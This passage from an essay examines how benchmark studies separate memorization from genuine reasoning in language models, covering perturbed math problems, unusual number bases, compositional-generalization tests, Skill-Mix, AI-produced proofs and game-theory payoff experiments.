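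Changing only the numbers in a question is a borderline case, because the old answer becomes wrong but the old method still works. The edit can therefore catch a model that recites answers, but not one that has stored the method. Yang and colleagues found two GSM-8K questions that differ in roughly this way. In the test question, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training question, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half one person's age and twice another's. Both questions ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages, which is 50 for Emil and 47 for Diane. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model trained on such pairs mostly memorizes solutions and may do poorly outside the patterns it has seen. They don't settle whether such a pair is contamination, but Diane's question is a semantic duplicate of Emil's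 by Spiesberger and colleagues' definition.

Changing a number in a problem sometimes changes the method needed to solve it. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a counting example. To count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, a solver can go through the cases one by one. With n − 1 copies of each of three letters and words of length n, there are more cases as n grows, but the solver can avoid them by starting from the 3ⁿ words that an unlimited supply would allow. Only three of those words (one letter repeated n times) need more than n − 1 copies of a letter, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. When Sun and colleagues finetuned Qwen models on problems that one approach solves, the models improved on harder problems of the same kind but showed little or no improvement on problems that needed a different approach.

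### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM-8K test questions into templates. They replaced names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions so that, for example, nobody ends up with half a toy. Each template produced 50 questions, which made 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They ran these on 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. They also made harder versions with extra clauses that matter, and a version with an irrelevant clause, called NoOp. These are some of the scores, in percent:

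| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Scores stayed close to those on the original problems when only the names changed, but fell more when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to replicate steps from their training data.

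The drops in the second column of scores are a weak basis for that conclusion, because a score on 100 questions depends a lot on luck. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, the number it gets right has a standard deviation of √(100p(1 − p)), or about 3.4 when p is 0.87. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested 25 models individually for statistically significant differences. Three did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. The paper also tested seven models from separate families as a group and found a decline of borderline significance (a p-value of 0.047 or 0.078, depending on which model represented each family). Models with no significant difference may still have been affected, because with only 100 original questions, the individual tests would often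 miss a real drop of five points.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. In their view, a reasoner that has understood a question should get every renamed version of it right, so any variation counts against the model. That is a very high standard, since people who understand a sum still sometimes forget to carry a digit.

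The number ranges were also a problem. One original question has 62 toys, but its template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of that question's sums right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6 percent with smaller, more natural ones. The gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9, though this is only one template out of 100.

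Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, followed this up by rerunning 20 of the open models. They fitted an equation for the probability P that a model answers a question correctly:

log(P / (1 − P)) = aₜ + βV + cγ

Here aₜ is how easy template t is for the model, V is 1 for a generated question and 0 for an original, and γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, which roughly measures how many digits the solver has to handle. A negative β means the model does worse on the new versions. β was significant for 8 of the 20 models without the γ term, but four of these were no longer significant once it was added. When the models wrote Python code and a computer did the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. Długosz and colleagues were left with two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B,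 for which they could find no explanation except patterns learned in training.

The original paper's data support them on Gemma. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that Gemma2-9B wrote in its answers and found that 98.9 percent were correct on the original questions and 98.3 percent on the new ones. At four equations per problem, that difference would lower the model's score by about 2 points, but the score fell by 8. So models probably relied somewhat on familiar questions in 2024, but only a few small ones show it clearly. New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score even then.

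### An irrelevant clause

The drop on NoOp questions is far too large to be luck, and ICLR Blogposts found it significant for all 25 models. It is less clear what the drop means. On the kiwi problem, o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. A schoolchild might do the same, assuming that the question wouldn't mention the small kiwis unless they mattered.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the NoOp questions, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses meant to be irrelevant, 945 of which were usable. Accuracy on these questions fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and passed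 only 117. On those 117, adding the clause lowered the models' scores by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

This is good evidence that current models ignore plainly irrelevant clauses, but weaker evidence that the other failures were reasonable. GPT-5.5 did the filtering, and if the same clauses mislead both it and the models under test, the filter removes the questions that would expose the mistake. One rejected clause claimed that a player's three-point baskets had been two-pointers, which does change the total, but another gave last month's sale price, which most people would ignore. Claude Opus, used as a second judge, passed 36 percent of the clauses, compared with 12 percent for GPT-5.5, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. Human judges would provide better evidence than either model.

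Some of the 2024 failures are also hard to excuse. One question listed the current prices of school supplies, mentioned that prices were 10 percent lower last year, and asked how much Liam should pay now. o1-preview mistakenly took 10 percent off the current prices.

### Edits that break the method

A model that had stored the right method for each type of problem could handle all the edits described so far. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, built a test that would be harder for such a model. They had 12 PhD students edit 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, each in two ways. One edit kept the original method usable, and the other made it fail. Both had to change the answer while altering as little text as possible. The team tested 18 models on the edited problems without code execution. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the change from the original problems in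 brackets.

| Model | Original | Method kept | Method broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 (+0.7) | 78.5 (−15.8) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 (−1.4) | 78.1 (−14.3) |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 (−5.0) | 39.4 (−27.6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 (−6.1) | 38.7 (−25.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 (−5.0) | 10.0 (−26.5) |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 (−13.6) | 5.7 (−15.4) |

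For every model except MetaMath, breaking the method cost far more than keeping it.

One of the problems asks for all integers n such that ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. If n is even, the left side is 0. If n = 2m + 1, the left side is m, so m = 2 and n = 5. The edited problem replaces the 4 with 9 and n/2 with n/3, and asks for the smallest n. Splitting into odd and even no longer helps, so the solver has to split by the remainder after division by 3. The answer is 10.

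Whether this is a new method depends on how we describe the old method. It is new to a solver who learned "try odd and even", but a solver who learned "split by the remainder after dividing by whatever is in the brackets" could use the same method again. The last two columns of the table therefore depend on the students' judgment of what counts as a method.

### Arithmetic in base 9

A tester can also keep the question the same and change the rules behind it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks, including addition in unusual number bases, a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. In base 9, digits carry at 9 instead of 10, so 45 + 36 is 82, not 81. A program that takes the base as an input would handle this easily, just as the minimax player handles reversed tic-tac-toe, while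 a table of ordinary sums would give 81.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 did consistently worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. Some addition scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt reduced GPT-4's drop in bases 9, 11 and 16 but did not eliminate it.

These models are more than three years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. A newer test, *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), changes facts instead of rules. It alters the entries in a database but keeps the wording of each question and the steps needed to answer it. When a question needed only a direct lookup, GPT-5.4 Mini was equally accurate on both databases, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.64 points lower on the altered one. On questions one level harder, Qwen3.5-9B lost 20.25 points and the small Gemma-4-E2B lost 31.65. Stronger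 models lost less, but their accuracy still fell.

### When the edited question is harder

A drop in accuracy after an edit may only mean that the new question is harder. This is a serious problem for MATH-Perturb, because Huang and colleagues wanted the method-breaking edits to require harder problem-solving skills. Some of those edits raise the degree of a polynomial, or make a number too large for trying every possibility to be feasible. A model with no memory of the originals would also do worse on these. So the 15.8 points that o1-mini lost reflect both added difficulty and misapplied methods, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

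The split between MATH's training and test problems helps a little. If a method-keeping edit made problems harder, scores should fall on both groups. MetaMath fell from 32.3 percent to 7.3 on problems from the training half and rose from 5.2 to 7.8 on problems from the test half, so it had evidently memorized training problems. The method-breaking edits show no such pattern. GPT-4o lost more on the training half, and o1-mini lost more on the test half. Their drops therefore don't look like recall of particular problems, although they could still come from applying familiar techniques where they don't fit. (The comparison would miss recall if the models had trained on both halves, which are public.)

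Wu and colleagues tried to match difficulty by choosing bases close to 10. The match isn't exact, since base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of and sums in base 9 are slightly longer. But all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, which is better evidence that familiarity matters. Base 16 has six extra digits, so difficulty can't easily explain why the models did better in it than in base 11. Familiarity explains the result well, because programmers often use bases 8 and 16, which makes both common in text.

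Even with matched difficulty, a model might fail because it didn't understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues checked for this by asking a much easier question under the same instructions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. A model that carries correctly on this question has understood what base 9 is, so its failures at addition need another explanation. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, but the other models often didn't, which makes their drops in performance harder to interpret.

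*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) controls for length by comparing base 7 with base 10 at the same number of digits. It gives a model 32 attempts at each of 50 problems in every condition and records the fraction of problems the model never solves. This helps separate a model that can't do base 7 from one that can but often makes mistakes. The match is again imperfect, because three-digit numbers only go up to 342 in base 7, compared with 999 in base 10.

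The most direct control would be to give people the same pairs of questions. If people also lose 15 points on the edited versions, a model's 15-point loss is not evidence of recitation. There is little evidence on how people do. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people might also do worse on unfamiliar rules under time pressure but could adapt with enough time. The students who edited the MATH problems checked each other's answers, which shows that the edited problems are solvable but not how much harder they are than the originals.

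### Recalled answers and ordinary mistakes

If a tester designs an edit so that different mistakes give different numbers, the tester can learn more from the wrong answers than from the size of the drop in accuracy. Suppose Oliver picks 40 kiwis on Friday and 60 on Saturday, and Sunday's kiwis make up half of the final total. The right answer is 200. A model that recalls the original answer will give 190. One that recalls the original method will double Friday's number and get 180. One that takes half of the 100 kiwis picked so far as Sunday's number will get 150. If 180 turns up much more often than 150, and a model that has never trained on the original problem doesn't show the same pattern, recall of the old method is the likely cause.

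Without such a design, it is hard to tell the causes of an error apart. In one MATH problem, ten people sit around a table and three are picked at random to present. The probability that the three sit in a row is 10/120 = 1/12. In the edited version, the three present in order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others. Only a third of the original cases meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of 20 attempts, but it sometimes answered 1/12. That answer could come from recalling the old solution or from overlooking the word "order", as a careless student might.

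Huang and colleagues counted how often a model's answer to a method-breaking version of a problem matched the correct answer to the original. Such matches made up less than 10 percent of errors for all but three of the 18 models. The exceptions included o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the two most accurate models. The count misses errors where a model applies the old method to the new numbers, because this usually produces a new wrong answer. So Huang and colleagues also read 20 wrong solutions, and attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorized methods or assumptions. These percentages are rough, because the sample was small and the researchers had to judge what caused each mistake.

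Another experiment tested the models without having to infer their reasoning from their mistakes. The prompt included the original problem and its solution, followed by the edited problem. When the edit kept the method, nearly every model improved. When the edit broke the method, the large commercial models solved 24 to 40 percent of the problems they had missed without the example, but they also failed some they had previously solved. These new failures equaled 18 to 40 percent of the earlier error count. Since the models had already solved the same problems without the example, the old solution must have misled them in many of these cases, though run-to-run variation accounts for some of the failures.

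## New combinations of familiar parts

A model with no stored method for a problem may still solve it by combining methods it does have. To test this, a researcher needs a problem that combines familiar parts in a way that doesn't appear in the model's training data. That was easy when researchers trained small models from scratch on tens of thousands of sentences, because they could list every combination in the training set, but nobody can do this for a model trained on much of the web.

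### When researchers controlled all the training data

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, trained models to translate English sentences into logical formulas. For "A cat smiled", the formula is

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁),

which means that there is a cat, x₁, and a smiling event, x₂, and that the cat does the smiling. In the training set, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake." In the test it is an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog." Plenty of other nouns appear as objects in training, so a model that has learned what "hedgehog" means and how objects work has everything it needs.

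The test covers 21 such cases, with 1,000 sentences each. Most of them put a familiar word in a new role, and a few need a new sentence structure. In training, for example, phrases like "on the plate" only describe the object of a sentence ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), but in the test they describe the subject ("The cake on the table burned"). The models scored 96 to 99 percent on new sentences of the kinds they had trained on, and 16 to 35 percent on the new combinations. Scores on the new combinations also had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points between runs that differed only in random seed, so the training data alone didn't determine which rules a model learned.

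Kim and Linzen picked the withheld combinations by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, found a way to measure how new the combinations in a whole test set are. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, and a model has to turn each question into a database query. A program generated the questions from 443 rules. Each rule is an "atom", and a group of rules that the program applied together is a "compound". The aim was to give the training and test sets nearly the same mix of atoms but very different mixes of compounds. The difference between two mixes is their divergence,

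D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α),

where pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set. The sum is called a Chernoff coefficient. It is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

Suppose that every question has one of two forms ("Who … it?" or "Did Nolan … it?") and one of two verbs ("direct" or "produce"). Call "who" with "direct" and "did" with "produce" the A pairings, and the other two the B pairings. In the test set, 10 percent of questions are A and 90 percent are B, split evenly within each group. Now compare two possible training sets:

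- If 90 percent of the training questions are A and 10 percent are B, the compound divergence is 1 − (0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9) ≈ 1 − (0.125 + 0.722) ≈ 0.15.
- If all the training questions are A, it is 1 − (1^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0^0.1 × 0.9^0.9) ≈ 1 − 0.126 ≈ 0.87.

Each form and each verb appears in half of the questions in every set, so the atom divergence is always 0. Removing the last few B questions from training raises the compound divergence from 0.15 to 0.87 because, with a small α, the measure depends mostly on whether a combination occurs in training at all. With α at 0.5, it would rise from 0.40 to 0.68.

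When Keysers and colleagues split CFQ at random, the compound divergence was 0, and three types of model trained from scratch scored 97 to 99 percent. On splits they made with a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of no more than 0.02, the same types of model averaged 15 to 19 percent, despite having about 96,000 training questions. The most common error was to leave something out. For example, when asked which female Spanish film producer was someone's spouse, the best model ignored "female". Across the splits, compound divergence predicted accuracy much better (R² between 0.81 and 0.88) than differences in length did (0.11 to 0.22).

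Low scores on such tests partly reflect the training examples. SCAN is a similar benchmark, in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the model trains on "jump" only by itself and is then tested on longer commands that contain it, which standard models usually get wrong. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) reports that standard models do this almost perfectly after simple changes to the mix of training examples. So the earlier failures don't show that these models can't learn to combine parts.

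### What pretraining does to the test

Pretrained models do much better on COGS. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) finetuned T5, a Google model pretrained on web text, and it scored 82.9 percent on the new combinations, compared with 56.1 percent for a similar model without pretraining. But T5's pretraining text almost certainly included sentences about people seeing, liking and feeding hedgehogs, so "hedgehog" as an object was new only in relation to the finetuning data.

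Psychologists use the wug test to check whether children form plurals by rule or from memory. An experimenter shows a child a made-up creature called a wug, then two of them, and asks for the plural. A child who answers "wugs" must be using a rule, because the word is new to them. With a familiar word like "slug", the child could simply remember having heard the plural.

Kim, Linzen and Paul Smolensky applied this idea to COGS in 2022. They replaced the withheld words in both the finetuning data and the test, and they did it in two ways. One was to use strings of letters such as "bahufowu", after searching T5's pretraining corpus to make sure the strings weren't there. T5 breaks an unfamiliar string into fragments that it already knows. The other was to add new entries to T5's vocabulary. Each entry needs its own embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the word inside the model, and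 the researchers tried random numbers and the average of the existing embeddings, among others. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Replacement for the withheld words | Whole test | Replaced words in a new role | Replaced words in a familiar role |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary English words) | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Random letters ("dvalcxw") | 69.2 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Pronounceable strings ("bahufowu") | 64.2 | 74.0 | 69.9 |
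| New entry, random embedding | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New entry, average embedding | 6.0 | 7.0 | 37.9 |

Scores on the whole test fell by 14 to 19 points with invented strings and by at least 51 points with new vocabulary entries. The researchers conclude that earlier work overestimated how well pretrained models combine parts.

The last two columns make this less clear for the invented strings. T5 was less accurate with invented words in every role, but it was no worse with "bahufowu" in a new role than in the role it had in training. With a random embedding, accuracy dropped from 79.3 percent in the familiar role to 36.8 percent in the new one. T5 could apply what it had learned about objects to a word made of familiar fragments, but often not to a word represented by an unfamiliar list of numbers, whereas a general rule for objects would work equally well for both.

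Pretraining seems to cause the difficulty with new entries. A smaller T5 scored 75 percent with no pretraining and 28 percent with full pretraining. But the decline wasn't steady. A version pretrained on 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of Wikipedia scored 79 percent.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes repeated the experiment with invented strings on COGS and extended it to SCAN and to GeoQuery, a set of human-written geography questions. Scores fell sharply only for the pretrained models. Replacing the words also changed how the models ranked. They compared rankings of six types of model using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Retraining the same models with new random seeds gave an average τ of 0.76, while the rankings before and after the replacement had a τ of about 0.6 on COGS and only 0.23 to 0.29 on SCAN.

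Different tests of combination also often rank models differently. Across 18 ways of splitting four datasets, the average τ between two splits was 0.22, so two models chosen at random would rank in the same order on both splits only about 61 percent of the time. A high score on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to combine parts.

Pretraining must provide more than recall of particular English phrases. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining on non-English text or computer code also raised scores on COGS and SCAN, which are both in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered the scores.

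The kind of new word still matters in somewhat newer models. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) reports on Qwen2.5 models trained on logic problems containing invented words. Switching to other invented words at test time made little difference, but switching to codes such as "x2435" did. With these codes, the largest model scored 57.8 percent after ordinary finetuning and 86.9 percent after meta-learning, which aims to make a model better at learning from examples.

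### More combinations than documents

A tester who can't inspect the corpus can try to generate so many combinations that no corpus could hold most of them. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, gave models a topic, such as sewing or dueling, and k skills picked at random from a list, such as metaphor, red herring and self-serving bias. The model had to write a few sentences on the topic that showed all k skills. The number of ways to pick k skills from N is

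N! / (k! (N − k)!).

There are about 41 billion ways to choose 4 skills from a list of 1,000, and 8.25 trillion ways to choose 5. Yu and colleagues estimate that a large training corpus has at most 50 billion sentences, far too few to cover every set of 5 skills.

Their own test was smaller, with 101 skills and 100 topics. That makes about 7.9 billion combinations of a topic and five skills, which is fewer than the number of sentences. Counting alone therefore doesn't settle the matter, and they also had to estimate how rare the skills are. They dropped the 17 most common skills and examined RedPajama, a public web corpus. On average, a remaining skill occurs in at most 1.44 percent of sentences, and a topic in at most 0.22 percent. If skills and topics occur independently of each other, the expected number of sentences containing one topic and one set of five skills is at most

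0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × (5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.07.

The corpus contains examples of at most about 7 percent of the combinations, but GPT-4 got full marks on 12 percent. Even if its successes included every combination in the corpus, at least 5 of those 12 percentage points, or about 40 percent of its successes, came from combinations that the corpus didn't contain. With six skills, the corpus covers at most 0.1 percent of combinations and GPT-4 got full marks on 8 percent, so nearly all of its successes were on new combinations. No other model tested in 2023 did well enough for this argument to work.

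The argument's weak point is its assumption that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. A politician's answer that contains a red herring, for example, is probably more likely than average to contain a loaded question too. If sets of five skills occur together 1.8 times as often as independence predicts, the bound rises above 12 percent and the argument for k = 5 fails. The argument for k = 6 fails only if sets of six occur together about 80 times as often as predicted, so the six-skill result is much safer. However, GPT-4 did the grading, and Yu and colleagues noticed that models tended to give higher grades to models from their own family.

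A model may not need any new ability to produce a combination that is certainly absent from its training corpus. There are 10²⁰ ways to pair two numbers of up to ten digits, and no corpus contains most of the sums, but the addition method taught in schools works for all of them. Similarly, a writer could combine a metaphor, a red herring and a syllogism about sewing by writing them one after another. This would be like playing tic-tac-toe and then Nim and adding up the points, where two lookup tables are enough to play both games perfectly.

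Yu and colleagues made this harder by limiting the length of the answer. A prompt might ask for three skills in two sentences, or four in three, so at least two skills have to share a sentence. In an answer about dueling, GPT-4 called victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground", which uses common-knowledge physics to make a comparison. The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average for a prompt with four skills. The test therefore does require fitting skills together to some extent, but the number of possible combinations doesn't measure how much.

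### Training the parts separately

Another approach is to train a model on two skills and then test it on problems that need both. This was part of OMEGA, the mathematics benchmark in which Sun and colleagues (a different Sun) also tested whether models could switch to a new method. OMEGA has 40 templates, each a program that generates problems of one type, with answers, at a chosen level of difficulty. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems at a time, and tested it along three axes:

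| Axis | Training problems | Test problems | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Easy versions of one type | Harder versions | +53 points on logic-grid puzzles, +8 on geometry |
| Compositional | Two skills, each by itself | Problems that need both skills | Little or none in most cases |
| Transformative | Problems that a standard method solves | Similar problems where that method fails or takes far too long | Little or none; accuracy mostly stayed near 0 |

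The exploratory gains didn't extend far. On problems about greatest common divisors, training on difficulty levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6 to 10 percent, but accuracy at level 5 was only 3 percent even after training on levels 1 to 4. On the transformative axis, training sometimes lowered accuracy. Before training, the model solved 70 percent of a set of matrix problems that called for an unusual approach, and afterwards it solved about 40 percent. Practice with the standard method had apparently made the model more likely to use it where it didn't work.

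In one experiment, training raised accuracy on counting shapes in rotated polygons by almost 70 percentage points, from a starting point of 13 percent. It also raised accuracy on a pattern-matching task from 6 percent to 22 percent. Gains like these mostly didn't carry over to problems that needed two skills at once.

It isn't always clear, though, that the two skills were enough. One pair consisted of finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. A test problem then asked for the greatest common divisor of

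f(x) = x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and g(x) = x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

These factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A solver who looked only for real roots would get 1 for f, and 2 and −2 for g, and would conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. To get the right answer, the solver has to treat polynomials as having factors, as integers do, and keep the factors that have no real roots. The training problems didn't require this, so failure could mean that the model can't combine its skills or that it lacks a third skill.

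Sun and colleagues also never rewarded the model for combining skills, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice at combining some skills would help with others. Their follow-up suggests that the choice of skills matters a great deal. With the two most successful pairs, the model gained 7.5 and 15 points on the combined problems. When the researchers swapped one skill in a pair for a similar one, the gain shrank, and when they swapped both, it often disappeared or became a loss. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if the skills are closely related. For writing, Yu and colleagues report preliminary evidence that finetuning on examples of combined skills raises Skill-Mix scores somewhat.

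OMEGA's scores are now mainly of historical interest. They come from a small, briefly trained model and from early-2025 systems such as o4-mini, whose accuracy fell to near zero at the highest difficulty levels. Models have since solved research problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

### New constructions in mathematics

An open problem is a good test of novelty because no published text contains its solution, but it is harder to tell how new the ideas in a solution are.

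In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were already known but that nobody seems to have applied them to this problem. The result therefore shows a high degree of compositional novelty. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics and has no obvious reason to play the result down, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

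The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, may be a different case. The conjecture implies that, for a wide range of optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction completely new, as her husband reported in a blog post the next day (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). She also compared the proof to the writing of someone on psychedelics, and complained that much of it was unclear and that it mentioned earlier results by name without discussing them properly.

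Moshkovitz is about as well placed as anyone to recognize a familiar construction, but this was a very early judgment. Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in OpenAI's release so far. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, has certified the Unique Games proof. This establishes that the proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. People were making progress on the problem too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result when they heard rumors of the AI proof.

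Whether a construction is completely new also depends on what size of parts one considers. At the level that Lean checks, every proof is a combination of familiar steps. Moshkovitz was presumably thinking of much larger parts, the constructions that specialists in her field know and reuse. Amnon Shashua, who runs an AI startup, made a similar claim about another result in an interview for Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*. He said Claude had solved a problem from 1979 with tools that no human mathematician would have thought of using. If the tools already existed, this was again a new combination, though one that experts found very surprising.

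According to the blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced 372 families of results, so most attempts probably failed. A few original ideas among thousands of attempts are enough for a historic release, especially when a program can check many of the proofs. The proofs are strong evidence that current models can produce combinations, and perhaps constructions, that no person had thought of, but much weaker evidence that a model will solve the next unfamiliar problem someone gives it.

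## New incentives and new causal structure

To find out what a model is aiming at, a researcher can keep the wording of a situation the same and change what each action leads to. Two-player games suit this kind of test because a few numbers define their incentives, and a researcher can rearrange those numbers without changing the story.

### Four numbers, four games

In the simplest of these games, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing what the other will choose. Each player then gets one of four payoffs:

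- R, the reward, if both cooperate;
- T, the temptation, for defecting while the other cooperates;
- S, the "sucker's payoff", for cooperating while the other defects;
- P, the punishment, if both defect.

The order of the four numbers determines the game. When T > R > P > S, it is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting pays more whatever the other player does, although both players would do better if both cooperated. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, built this game from the numbers 10, 5, 3 and 2, and made three others by reassigning the same numbers:

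| Game | R | T | P | S | Best reply to C | Best reply to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | D | D |
| Snowdrift (or Chicken) | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 | D | C |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | C | D |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | C | C |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who expects the other to defect would earn 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so defecting is better. Swapping these two payoffs turns the game into Snowdrift, where cooperating is better for that player. A story about two companies choosing their strategies fits both games equally well.

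A player who isn't sure what the other will do has to weigh the possibilities. If the other player cooperates with probability q, the average advantage of cooperating over defecting is

q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is −5q − (1 − q), which is always negative, and in Prisoner's Delight it is always positive. In Snowdrift it is 1 − 6q, so cooperating scores more than defecting only if q is below 1/6. In Stag Hunt it is 6q − 1, so cooperating scores more only if q is above 1/6. "It wants points" therefore predicts a definite move in the first two games, but in Snowdrift and Stag Hunt it predicts a move only when combined with a claim about what the player expects.

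### Five stories

Lorè and Heydari combined each of four games with five stories: a summit between two countries, a meeting between two company heads, two industry leaders choosing environmental policies, two colleagues competing for promotion, and two friends choosing a code of conduct. They ran each of the 20 pairings 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. These models are now outdated, but few later studies separate the story from the game's structure as cleanly.

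To compare the influence of stories and games, Lorè and Heydari measured how much worse a statistical model predicted the choices when they left out a given story or game. For GPT-3.5, each of the five stories mattered more than any of the games, but none of them mattered much. Their importance scores add up to about 0.05, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in Prisoner's Delight, where defecting is never the better choice. It explained one such choice by writing that 2 points was higher than 3.

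GPT-4's choices depended more on the game than on the story. With most stories, it tended to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift and to cooperate in Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight. Lorè and Heydari conclude that GPT-4 sorted the games into these two groups but could not fully distinguish the games within each group.

The formula above suggests a more favorable interpretation, since a player who wants points and expects the other to cooperate more than one time in six should make these choices. But so should a player who looks for the 10 and picks whichever action could earn it. A tester could separate the two with a Stag Hunt in which R = 10, T = 9, P = 8 and S = 0. A player who looks for the 10 would cooperate, while a player who wants points and thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect would defect, because defecting has an expected payoff of 8.5 points and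 cooperating only 5.

The exception was the story about friends, in which GPT-4 always cooperated, whatever the payoffs. But the stated objective was also different: to choose whatever would most benefit the friendship and fit the model's personal values, whereas in the story about company heads it was to make the largest profit. Success was measured in points in both stories. When GPT-4 explained a choice to cooperate with the friend, it wrote that the friendship would matter beyond the score. A player with that aim could reasonably cooperate in all four games, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4 ignored the incentives.

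### Taking the story away

In *GT-HARMBENCH* (2026), Cobben, Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 15 newer models. They had GPT-5.1 write 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, each with the structure of one of six games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defense minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. The researchers tested models on the story alone, the story with numerical payoffs added, and the payoffs alone.

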